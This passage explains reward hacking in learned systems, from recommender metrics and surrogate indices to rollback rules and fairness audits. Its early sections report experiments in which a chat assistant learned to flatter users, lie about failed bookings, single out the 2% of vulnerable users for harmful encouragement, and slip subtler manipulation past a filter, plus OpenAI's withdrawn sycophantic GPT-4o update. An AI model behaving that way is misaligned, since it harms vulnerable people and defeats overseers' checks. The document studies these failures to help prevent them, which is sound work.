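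- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The assistant learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. The manipulative replies arose through random variation in what the assistant wrote, as the training method had no special way of searching for them.

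At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which most users approved of sound advice. The rest were vulnerable, and their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful impulses, while giving appropriate advice to everyone else.

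A small calculation shows why a rare group is enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate a harmful reply +1 and a sound reply −0.5, while other users rate the harmful reply −1 and the sound reply +0.5.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.48 |
| Harmful replies for everyone | −0.96 |
| Harmful replies for vulnerable users only | 0.51 |

If the assistant can't tell users apart, sound advice earns far more reward overall. Once it can, it can target the 2% of users who are vulnerable without losing reward from the other 98%, so any gain from the 2% raises the total. The average rating rises only slightly, which looks like a small improvement. Random checks can also easily miss the problem, since a sample of 20 conversations has a 67% chance of including no vulnerable user.

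Williams and colleagues tried safeguards with limited success. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some settings the assistant then learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

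Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language also often failed to distinguish manipulative models from the original model. Reading the manipulative models' private reasoning was of limited help, because training had distorted that reasoning to justify whatever had earned approval.

These experiments show what training can produce if users give this kind of feedback, but not how many real users do. The researchers say the setting with risky first-time decisions was unrealistic. The background descriptions also made vulnerable users easier to identify than they might be from a single real question, though an assistant that remembers months of conversations may have plenty of clues.

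### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT assistant, because the update had made the model too eager to please. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), reported that besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

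OpenAI trains its assistant on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

It is easy to see how separate tests could miss this. Suppose that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and that each of two new signals favours flattery by 0.12. With either new signal alone, the honest reply still leads by 0.08. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

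Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable user results more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

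The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will also raise its score on a test of approval. The tests also measured usage and which of two replies people preferred, and flattery could plausibly improve both. Intuit's audit has many weaknesses, but it measures something other than what the judge rewarded.

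OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The quick response is reassuring, but it depended on the behaviour being obvious to many people. An assistant that misled only 2% of its users would have attracted much less attention.

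The company promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to give more weight to experts' impressions. It also said it would block a launch over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B tests looked good. These changes should make a similar mistake easier to catch, but they mostly concern testing and do not settle how much user approval should count in the reward.

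OpenAI defended ratings as often helpful, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A designer could therefore penalise disapproval and ignore approval, which would remove the direct reward for flattery. This would not have prevented the lies about bookings in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, because users there gave a thumbs-down to honest reports of a failure.

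## Testing a reward against long-term outcomes

OpenAI's A/B tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update partly because they measured approval, which was also part of the reward. To test a changed reward, a team needs a measure that training did not target and enough time for the effects to appear. It makes sense to begin with quick tests that put no users at risk.

| Test | What it can reveal about reward hacking | What it misses |
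|---|---|---|
| Off-policy evaluation | A higher reward that comes with a fall in some other measure in the log | Items the old policy never showed, and slow changes in users |
| Simulation | Exploits that depend on behaviour the designers have modelled, even over long periods | Reactions that nobody built into the simulator |
| Short A/B test | How real users react in the first days or weeks | Effects that build up over months |
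| Long-running hold-back group | Gains that fade or reverse | Harm that the team doesn't measure, or that reaches both groups |

### From recorded data to live users

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's results from logged data alone. In the earlier example, importance weighting predicted that showing item A 90% of the time would raise clicks from 210 to 290 per 1,000 displays. If the log also records which users benefited, the same weights give an estimate of 3 × 9 + 144 × 1/9 = 43 people helped, down from 147. A team that logs this second measure can catch the exploit before deploying the new policy. But the estimate is very uncertain, because three users account for 27 of the 43.

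Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* that models with better offline scores, measured on recorded data, often had flat or negative results in live A/B tests. They say this usually happens when the proxy reward doesn't match long-term satisfaction well enough, so a better model optimises the wrong target more effectively.

Simulations can also exaggerate benefits. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) built a simulator from Kuaishou's public logs that predicts how users respond to videos, when they leave and when they come back. In the simulator, next-day retention was 0.618 with their new method and 0.587 with an older one, a gain of about 5%. In the live app, the gain over the same older method was 0.053%. The simulator ranked the two methods correctly,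 but its estimate of the benefit was far too high to be useful for weighing that benefit against any drawbacks.

Short A/B tests use real people, and their results usually point in the right direction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Tests at these platforms typically last between three days and three months. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign later, but said that systematic evidence is scarce. Platforms tend to stop tests that look bad, so they rarely learn what the long-term effects would have been.

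One listed exception is changes to content quality, where reward hacking is most likely. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, people put more effort into refining their searches in the first weeks, which a team that rewarded searches per visit would have counted as a success. Over time, people lost confidence and came back less often.

Short tests also understate slow effects. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures about 28% of it. Short tests under-represent occasional users too. Someone who opens the app on one day in 30 has a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test.

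A hold-back group is a random group of users who keep the old version of a product for months or years after everyone else has switched. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes one at Facebook that gets none of the changes the company tests, which lets Facebook measure the combined effect of many experiments. Such a group can't show which change caused any harm. To judge a new reward, a team has to withhold only that reward from the group and keep the rest of the product the same for everyone.

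Even then the two groups may affect each other. If both policies train on shared data, the old policy gradually learns from behaviour that the new one produced. Training each policy only on data from its own group would prevent this, but that data would differ from what the policy would train on after a full launch.

A hold-back group is also of little use for measuring effects on well-being unless it is very large. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a team needs about 6,300 survey responses from each group. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000 responses per group, which at a 2% response rate means sending the survey to nearly 8 million people in each.

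### When an early signal can stand in for a late outcome

Companies cannot wait a year to judge every change, so many use a surrogate, an early signal that stands in for a long-term outcome. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same quantity, such as using viewing in the first two weeks to estimate viewing over two months. A surrogate index combines several early signals to predict the long-term outcome.

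Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, states the condition under which a surrogate is valid:

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the late outcome, T is the version the user had, S is the early signals, and X is what the team knew about the user beforehand. The condition means that once you know a user's early signals, learning which version they had doesn't change your prediction of the outcome. It fails if, for example, the new version also affects the outcome in a way the early signals don't pick up.

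If the prediction comes from earlier users, the relationship between the early signals and the outcome must also be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls this condition comparability.

A new reward can raise a surrogate that is positively correlated with the long-term outcome without improving that outcome. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate a situation that Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) describe in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. A streaming service tests a new reward, using weekly viewing as a surrogate for whether people still subscribe a year later.

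| Users | Weekly hours, old reward | Weekly hours, new reward | Subscribers after a year, old reward | Subscribers after a year, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with a lot of free time | 10 | 11 | 720 | 720 |
| 200 with little free time | 4 | 3 | 120 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 840 | 820 |

Under either reward, people who watch more are more likely to stay. In the old data, 60% of those who watch four hours stay and 90% of those who watch ten, a difference of 5 percentage points per hour. A surrogate index based on those data would predict that the extra 0.6 hours raises retention by 3 points, giving 870 subscribers, but the actual number falls to 820.

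The prediction fails because free time makes people both watch more and keep their subscriptions. Under the new reward, some people watch an extra hour without becoming more likely to stay, and some who were already close to leaving cancel.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it has led to deaths in medicine. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved the drug, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

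In the streaming example, separate results for each group would reveal the problem, because viewing falls among people with little free time. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a way to score a proxy's reliability and find the groups of users for whom it fails. This only works if the company has recorded something that distinguishes the groups, and few logs include users' free time.

### Finding and correcting a bad surrogate

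To check whether viewing and retention rise together without being misled by differences in users' free time, a company can compare past experiments instead of past users. Random assignment gives both groups in an experiment a similar mix of busy and idle people, so if the changes that raised viewing also tended to raise retention, free time is an unlikely explanation.

Chance can still create a false pattern. If one test group happens to have more people with free time, both its viewing and its retention will look high even if the change did nothing. To prevent this, analysts can split each experiment's users at random, then compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. Workshop participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments, but said few platforms have enough long experiments. A platform needs at least as many long experiments as there are signals in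 the index.

A company may not notice that its surrogate is bad. Chen tested a surrogate index on data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers. Its estimate of the campaign's effect on purchases was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect 7% of the time. A statistical check for this kind of error detected it in 11% of trials. The same check detected the problem in an advertising data set with 14 million users, so only large companies can rely on it.

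Chen recommends correcting the surrogate with the outcomes of people who joined the experiment early. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is:

real effect among early joiners + (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect among early joiners)

In the streaming example, suppose the real effect among early joiners is −2.0 percentage points, while the index predicts +3.1 for them and +3.0 for everyone. The corrected estimate is −2.0 + (3.0 − 3.1) = −2.1, so the index's error barely affects it. The method assumes that early joiners are like everyone else, and it becomes unreliable when the outcome is rare.

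A surrogate is most likely to fail once someone tries to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds, in past experiments, that activity after 7 days correlates with activity after 60. The company could then send a notification every seven days, which would raise the surrogate without giving users a reason to stay. A policy rewarded for the surrogate could learn to do the same, so a team should judge the policy by some measure other than the surrogate in its reward.

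### Netflix's tests of its own surrogates

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how often relying on a surrogate would have led Netflix to the wrong decision. For 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, they compared a prediction based on the first 14 days with the result after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the prediction, 79% were significantly better at 63 days, and none were significantly worse. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the versions that were significantly better at 63 days.

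This is reassuring for everyday decisions, but less so for reward hacking. About 79% of the 63-day results weren't statistically significant, so always predicting "no difference" would have been right that often. The 63-day outcome is a daily average that includes the first 14 days, so the surrogate already covers 22% of the period it predicts. Also, 63 days may be too short to detect a reversal like the one in Facebook's two-year clickbait test.

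Netflix has since used 123 past tests to compare rules for deciding what to launch. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the comparison led the company to adopt a new proxy metric, which it had computed for 257 tests.

Netflix avoids using retention alone as the training reward. Pan and colleagues describe rewards based on what a member does with a title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. A member may take weeks to finish a series, so a model predicts the missing responses from what the member has done so far. The team then trains a policy on the new reward, runs an A/B test and revises the reward again. Repeating this cycle risks a false positive, because if a team tries 20 rewards that make no real difference, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement.

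Netflix's 2026 systems show how hard it is to interpret viewing behaviour. In *GenPage* (2026), a series that someone binge-watches in one night earns a higher reward than a film they watch for ten minutes, and a title they abandon gets a negative reward. *GenRec* (2026) lists recommending too much binge-watching, at the expense of discovery, among the failures its rewards should prevent. Both views are reasonable, since a binge may be a good sign for one series but part of a bad pattern over a year. A reward that scores each title separately can't account for the longer pattern.

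### Rewarding return visits

Cai and colleagues used retention as a reward at Kuaishou, training a policy to shorten the time between a user leaving the app and reopening it. At each request, the policy sets the weights on eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

Return time is difficult to use as a reward because it is known only hours or days later and depends on news events, weekends and how active the person already was. The researchers therefore divided each return time by a predicted one, and trained separate policies for more and less active users.

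*ResAct* (2022) warns that heavy users can dominate training. If the reward is 1 divided by the number of days until the next visit, cutting a heavy user's gap between visits by a tenth, from 0.5 days to 0.45, adds 0.22 to the reward. The same proportional cut for someone who returns every ten days adds only 0.011.

By the end of the live test, app opens were 0.450% higher than under the older method, daily users 0.2% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. These measures rose slowly for 80 days, then sharply until day 100, so a two-week test would have missed most of the gain. Cai and colleagues don't explain the sharp rise. The policy was also rewarded for watch time and interactions, so the result doesn't show the effect of rewarding retention alone. The researchers also didn't report whether users were more satisfied.

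Spotify looks for signs of retention at the level of a single podcast, album or playlist. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes one model that predicts whether a user will briefly try an item, and another that predicts how strong a listening habit will follow. Suppose 10% of users would try podcast A and then listen on two days, while 5% would try podcast B and listen on eight. Multiplying the predictions gives an expected 0.2 days of listening per recommendation for A and 0.4 for B, even though A would get twice as many first plays. Spotify tested long-term optimisation of podcast recommendations against a system that maximised first plays, and reported a substantial effect. Because the habit takes months to observe, the system predicts it from early signals, so all the conditions on surrogates apply here too.

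Other companies reward behaviour that tends to come before retention. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Google researchers looked for behaviour that predicts more frequent visits five months later. They compared users who started with the same visiting frequency, which removes some of the distortion caused by differences in free time. Pinterest's 2026 system, described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, penalises views of less than a second, because users who close an image that quickly are more likely to end the session.

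### What users learn slowly from ads and notifications

Some rewards do harm because people learn to ignore the product. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether bad ads on Google's search page make people less willing to click on any ads, an effect they call ads blindness. A long A/B test can't easily measure this because showing more ads also has a large direct effect on clicks. That direct effect varies with the season and with other updates, which can hide the smaller effect of what users have learned.

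They solved this with two experimental designs.

- After months on different versions, both groups switch to the same one. Any difference that remains comes from what the users learned.
- One group sees the new version throughout. Every day, Google also shows it to a fresh sample of people who normally see the old version. Both groups see the same version that day, so differences in their clicks reflect their different pasts.

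Across ten changes, each studied for about three months, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. As a result, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that both users and the business benefited. Short tests could have favoured more ads. Even three months may be too short, since Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the music service Pandora in which the effects of extra ads after a year could be more than double those at two months.

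The first design could also help detect user tampering. If a new reward has changed what people want, the change should still be visible after both groups return to the old policy. But a recommender would show the groups different items because their histories differ, so researchers would need to show both groups the same items for a while.

Facebook sent some users only the few notifications it considered most relevant, and their usage fell. The team kept the experiment going for a year, during which usage slowly recovered and then rose above the comparison group's. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the team's explanation that behaviour took a long time to change and that fewer interruptions led people to open the app of their own accord. The quoted passages give no figures, so the size of the gain is unclear.

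Meta (2022) describes a related problem at Instagram. A model chose who would receive a daily notification by predicting who would click on it, and the click rate rose significantly. But many of the notifications went to very active users, who would have seen the same stories anyway, so the click rate included visits that the notifications hadn't caused.

### Whether retention escapes the problem

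Retention is closer to lasting value than clicks are, because people decide whether to come back after they have been disappointed or pleased.

A return visit shows only that someone expected the product to be better than the alternatives. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the benefit of a visit can drop from 10 to 1 without anyone leaving.

A lack of alternatives can hide even more harm. When the model's "moreishness" reaches 0.92, a visit leaves users 1.5 units worse off than the alternative would, so they quit. If the alternative loses a fifth of its value, perhaps because a rival service closes, the same visit leaves them 2.8 units better off than the alternative would, so they return. An A/B test partly corrects for this because both groups have the same alternatives. But if few users have an alternative, retention will be similar under a good reward and a bad one, so the test won't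 detect the harm.

Habit is a bigger problem because a policy can create it. Spotify's researchers assume that listening habits contribute to satisfaction, which is plausible for a weekly podcast. But a habit of opening a video feed at 2 a.m. would raise retention just as well. A team could look for unwanted habits by asking people in both groups whether they would like to use the product more, less or about the same amount.

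There is some evidence that returning to a platform is different from finding its content worthwhile. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which users of a large social media platform would come back to watch videos the next day. Asking users whether a video was "worth your time" did not improve the predictions, but asking how likely they were to return for similar posts raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. The first question may be too easy to answer favourably, or people may return for videos they don't think are worth their time.

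Meta then changed its ranking to include predictions of how users would answer the question about returning. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, so users apparently saw fewer things they disliked. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not establish whether the change has long-term value.

Retention can be a perverse measure for advisers, because a student who has mastered fractions has no reason to return to a fractions tutor, while a client who is still confused may return every day. The result of the advice is a better measure. Oralytics measures brushing, and Intuit's audit tries to measure profits.

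### Warning signs and a rule for rolling back

The clearest warning sign of reward hacking is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure stays flat or falls. That measure could be a survey of randomly chosen users, as long as training never uses the answers. The survey should include people who have stopped using the product, since they are the most likely to have been harmed.

Dismissals give an earlier warning because they respond more strongly than retention. In Meta's 14-day test, the fall in negative feedback was 16 times its margin of error, while the rise in sessions barely exceeded its own margin. But dismissals can also fall because unhappy users have left or stopped pressing the button.

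A team should also watch whether recommendations are concentrating on fewer items. One measure is the effective number of items, 1/Σp², where p is each item's share of displays. In the ten-item example of Goodhart's law, this number starts at 10, with 27 people helped per 1,000 displays. It falls to 2 when the policy shows only A and B, in equal shares, and 95 people are helped. It falls to 1 when the policy shows only A, and 30 are helped. Concentration rises both when the policy improves and when it gets worse, so a rise is a reason to inspect the favoured items but not to withdraw the policy automatically.

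The team should agree before the test on what would make it stop. A rule might look like this, with limits that depend on how serious the possible harm is:

1. Choose an independent measure and the largest acceptable fall in it, say 1%.
2. Launch only if the A/B test rules out a larger fall. A result of −0.3% with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8% to +0.2% passes. The same result with an interval from −1.6% to +1.0% does not, so the test continues.
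3. After the launch, keep a hold-back group on the old reward for at least six months, and set the review dates in advance.
4. Roll back if the reward is up but the independent measure is down by more than 1% at two reviews in a row.
5. Roll back at once, without waiting for a review, if the policy causes serious harm such as dangerous advice.

The second step prevents a harmful reward from passing just because the test was too small to detect the harm. Fixed review dates matter because frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A team that checks ten times at the usual 5% significance level has about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" difference when there is none.

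Rolling back the reward restores the old policy but doesn't undo changes in users' behaviour. In the experiment on X, after the algorithm was switched off, people kept following the accounts they had found through it. The log also still contains the behaviour that the bad reward encouraged, and the old policy will learn from it when it next trains. The team should therefore label data with the reward in use when it was collected, so that the affected period can be excluded from training.

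## Running a fairness audit of a learned policy

A rollback rule based only on an average can leave in place a reward that harms a minority. Suppose a new reward raises the share of satisfied users by 2 percentage points among 90% of users and lowers it by 10 points among the other 10%. The average change is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8 points. Per 1,000 users, 18 more people in the large group are satisfied and 10 fewer in the small one.

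A fairness audit checks whether a system's benefits and harms differ between groups of users or suppliers. The auditor names the groups and the harm, chooses a measure, obtains data, compares the groups, tests how certain the difference is, traces its cause and reports the result.

### Why a minority can bear the harm

Training maximises the total reward from all users, so a group with 10% of the activity has little influence on what the policy learns. A policy that can recognise the group may also learn to exploit it, as the chat assistant did with vulnerable users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

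Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta study that looked for a concentrated effect of this kind. The figures here come from 段's Chinese-language report for the news site cnyes. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers, of whom 223 said that Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies. Posts that Meta classed as close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what these 223 saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. The average across all the teenagers, weighted equally, is about 4.7%, which largely obscures the higher figure.

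### Naming the groups and the harm

The auditor should choose groups that the reward could plausibly harm. For a reward based on watch time, these might be teenagers, people who struggle to stop watching, or speakers of a language with few good videos. The audit also needs separate groups for suppliers, such as new creators. When Kuaishou trained on users' reactions, for example, videos with little or no viewing history lost many of their views.

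An auditor should group users by information that predates the test. If the auditor groups them by how they feel afterwards, the policy may have changed who belongs to each group. Meta's researchers stressed that their study showed only a correlation, and that some of the teenagers may have sought out the posts. A company could learn more by asking users about body image first, randomly assigning them to different rewards in an A/B test, and then comparing the results within the vulnerable group.

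The harm has to be specific enough to measure. "Teenagers are worse off" is too vague, but an auditor can use a survey to check whether fewer teenagers say the session was worth their time.

### Four measures of fairness

**Difference in user benefit.** Let Y be the benefit to a user, such as 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. The effect of the new reward on group g is

Δ(g) = E[Y | new reward, g] − E[Y | old reward, g]

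and the difference between groups a and b is Δ(a) − Δ(b). In the opening example it is 2 − (−10) = 12 points. An auditor should report both effects as well as the difference, because a gain of 14 points in one group and 2 in the other also gives 12.

**Exposure of suppliers relative to merit.** Exposure is a supplier's share of displays, with less weight for positions that fewer people look at. Exposure is proportional to merit if

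exposure(a)/merit(a) = exposure(b)/merit(b)

The audit's result depends on how the auditor defines merit. In the earlier example with two items, A helps 3% of the people who see it and B helps 16%. If merit means helping people, B should get 0.16/(0.16 + 0.03) = 84% of displays. If merit means clicks, A should get 60%, because 30% of people click A and 20% click B. An audit that uses clicks as merit therefore repeats the mistake in the reward.

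**Calibration of the reward model by group.** A reward model that predicts satisfaction is calibrated for group g if, for every score s,

P(satisfied | score = s, g) = s

A model is calibrated for a group if 76% of the items it scores 0.76 satisfy the group's members. Suppose the model scores a type of video 0.76 for everyone, but these videos satisfy 80% of a group that makes up 90% of users and 40% of a group that makes up the other 10%. Since 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76, the model is calibrated overall, but it overestimates satisfaction in the small group by 36 percentage points. With the threshold of 0.75 that Christakopoulou and colleagues used, the videos would earn their full reward in both groups.

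**Worst-group outcome.** This is the benefit in whichever group does worst under a policy π:

W(π) = min over g of E[Y | π, g]

In the opening example, the worst-group outcome falls from 60% to 50%, although the average rises. But if the small group had started at 80% and fallen to 70%, the worst-group outcome would have risen from 60% to 62%. The measure reflects only the worst-off group, so it can miss harm to other groups.

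### Where the measures conflict

Fairness to suppliers can leave users worse off. If merit is defined as helping people, exposure proportional to merit gives A 16% of displays and helps about 139 people per 1,000, while showing only B helps 160. A platform might still accept that loss, since a new supplier that gets no displays can't show that its work is good.

Seeking equal gains across groups can conflict with improving the outcome for the worst-off group. Suppose a new reward raises satisfaction from 60% to 70% in one group and from 60% to 62% in the other. The outcome for the worst-off group improves by 2 points, but the groups are now 8 points apart. An auditor who looks only at the gap between groups would prefer the old reward, even though both groups were less satisfied under it.

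Calibration doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. If a kind of video satisfies 80% of one group and 70% of another, a calibrated model scores it 0.8 and 0.7, and a threshold of 0.75 rewards the video only in the first group. To reward it equally in both, the designer needs a different threshold for each group or a score that is wrong for one of them.

The change in benefit within each group is the most useful main measure for an audit of reward hacking against users, because it shows directly whether any group became worse off. Calibration is better suited to finding the cause. The auditor should choose the main measure before seeing any results, because with four measures and several groups, almost any policy will look fair on at least one comparison.

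### Obtaining data from inside and outside the company

| Source | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own logs and surveys | The reward, the displays and the outcomes for real users | Whatever the company doesn't record or release |
| Automated test accounts | A controlled comparison of what two kinds of user are shown | Whether real people benefit |
| Donated data | Real histories, linked to survey answers | People who don't donate |
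| Platform data access | Large collections of posts | Data that the platform leaves out |

Even an internal auditor with access to the logs would often be wrong to blame the recommender for everything a group clicked on. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited a mobile news app using six months of its logs, treating stated interests, recommendations and clicks as separate evidence. Where a recommendation list existed for the same day, 11.29% of clicks went to an article on it, compared with 9.13% expected by chance. Many clicks came through other routes, such as headlines, search and notifications.

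Park also compared each person's clicks with an equally large random sample of their recommendations, because five clicked articles can cover at most five categories, while fifty recommended articles may cover ten. Only 251 of the 1,583 users had enough data for the strictest comparison, which required at least five clicks and 20 recommended items, among other criteria. In that group, clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations, by 0.082 on an index that adds up the squared share of each category. That is roughly the difference between reading five categories equally and reading three and a half. An audit like this excludes most occasional users, whom a reward may serve worst.

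Outsiders who can't see the reward can still create accounts that differ in one respect and compare what each receives. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, did this on TikTok in December 2025. They paired an account registered to a 16- or 17-year-old with one registered to a 20- or 21-year-old of the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). Software ran each pair for an hour a day for ten days, watching and liking videos that matched the interest and skipping the rest.

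A language model that can read images then classified the 7,095 videos. It found some form of advertising in 11% of the minors' videos and 23% of the adults'. To measure targeting, the researchers took the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracted the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. If 60% of the ads shown to a minor's beauty account were about beauty, compared with 20% for minors' accounts with other interests, the targeting effect would be 40 percentage points.

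EU law forbids TikTok from targeting minors with the ads it sells, and the researchers found no evidence that it did. But promotional videos by influencers and brands, which the ban doesn't cover, matched the minors' interests closely. The effect was five to eight times as strong as for the ads TikTok sold to reach adults.

The pairing is a strength because the two accounts differ in little besides their stated age. But the sample is much smaller than the total of 7,095 videos suggests. There were only three accounts for minors, and one of them received 169 of their 265 ads. The statistical test treated ads shown to the same account as independent, which they aren't, so it overstated the certainty of its result. Adding more pairs of accounts would help more than running the audit for more days.

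Test accounts can also represent a group that barely affects a company's averages. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used accounts set to Kyrgyz, on machines in Kyrgyzstan, to record YouTube's recommendations. This method measures exposure but not benefit, because a test account can't feel satisfaction or regret about what it is shown.

Auditors can combine donated data with surveys to link what people saw to their wellbeing. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and classified 27% as highly likely to be addicted. It then invited all of them to request their data from TikTok, as EU privacy law entitles them to do, and donate it. The study accepted only viewing histories that covered at least 90 different days, so it could examine established habits but not new or occasional users. People willing to share their history may also differ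 from those who refuse. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay algorithm that relied on the same legal right, reports that getting the data often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

Some platforms let researchers download public posts. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and platforms that ask to see drafts before publication. It also notes that platforms decide which formats, types of account and historical records to include, and that the resulting data differs from what ordinary users see. If the missing posts are mostly in one format or language, a comparison between groups will be biased. Public posts also don't show who saw them, so on their own they aren't enough to establish that a policy treats one group of users worse.

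### Comparing the groups and testing uncertainty

Suppose the audit in the opening example has 200 survey answers from the small group under each reward. With satisfaction near 60%, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 9.6 points either side of the estimate.

| Measured fall in the small group | 95% confidence interval | Chance of detecting a real fall of this size |
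|---|---|---|
| 10 points | −19.6 to −0.4 | 53% |
| 5 points | −14.6 to +4.6 | 17% |

A fall of 10 points is barely detectable, and a fall of 5 usually goes undetected. If the auditor reports a 5-point fall only as "no significant difference", readers may conclude that there is no problem, even though the data are consistent with a fall of 14 points. The auditor should therefore publish the confidence interval.

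To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall, the audit needs about 380 answers per arm if the fall is 10 points and about 1,500 if it is 5. If 2% of people respond, getting 1,500 answers requires surveying 75,000 members of the small group in each arm. Surveying all users evenly would mean asking ten times as many people, so it is far more efficient to sample the small group more heavily and reweight the answers when calculating the overall average.

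Small samples can also exaggerate harm. With 200 answers per arm, an estimated fall must be about 10 points or more to reach significance. If the true fall is 5 points, any significant fall will therefore be at least about twice the real one.

Checking many groups makes false alarms likely. With 20 groups and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, but a fall then has to reach about 15 points to be significant. A better approach is to name two or three main groups in advance and treat unexpected differences in other groups as leads to check on new data.

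### Tracing the cause to the reward

A gap between groups can have causes other than reward hacking, so the auditor should compare how the reward and the benefit changed in the harmed group.

| In the harmed group | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, satisfaction falls | Reward hacking | Which items gained displays, and which term of the reward favoured them |
| Predicted satisfaction rises, surveyed satisfaction falls | A reward model that is wrong about this group | Calibration by group |
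| Reward and satisfaction both fall | A policy that serves the majority at this group's expense, or has too little data on the group | Training with more data from the group, or more weight on it |

In the first two cases, more training would probably make things worse. In the third, the reward may be sound, and changing it could hurt everyone.

The most convincing test is to retrain the policy without the suspect term and give that version to a third random set of users. If satisfaction in the small group recovers, the term was responsible. If it doesn't, the auditor should look for another cause, such as a catalogue with few good items in the group's language. Only the company can run this test, so external auditors can usually show that a gap exists but not which part of the reward produced it.

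### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles are relevant to fairness audits.

| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them |
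| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include testing and adapting recommender systems |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit of compliance |
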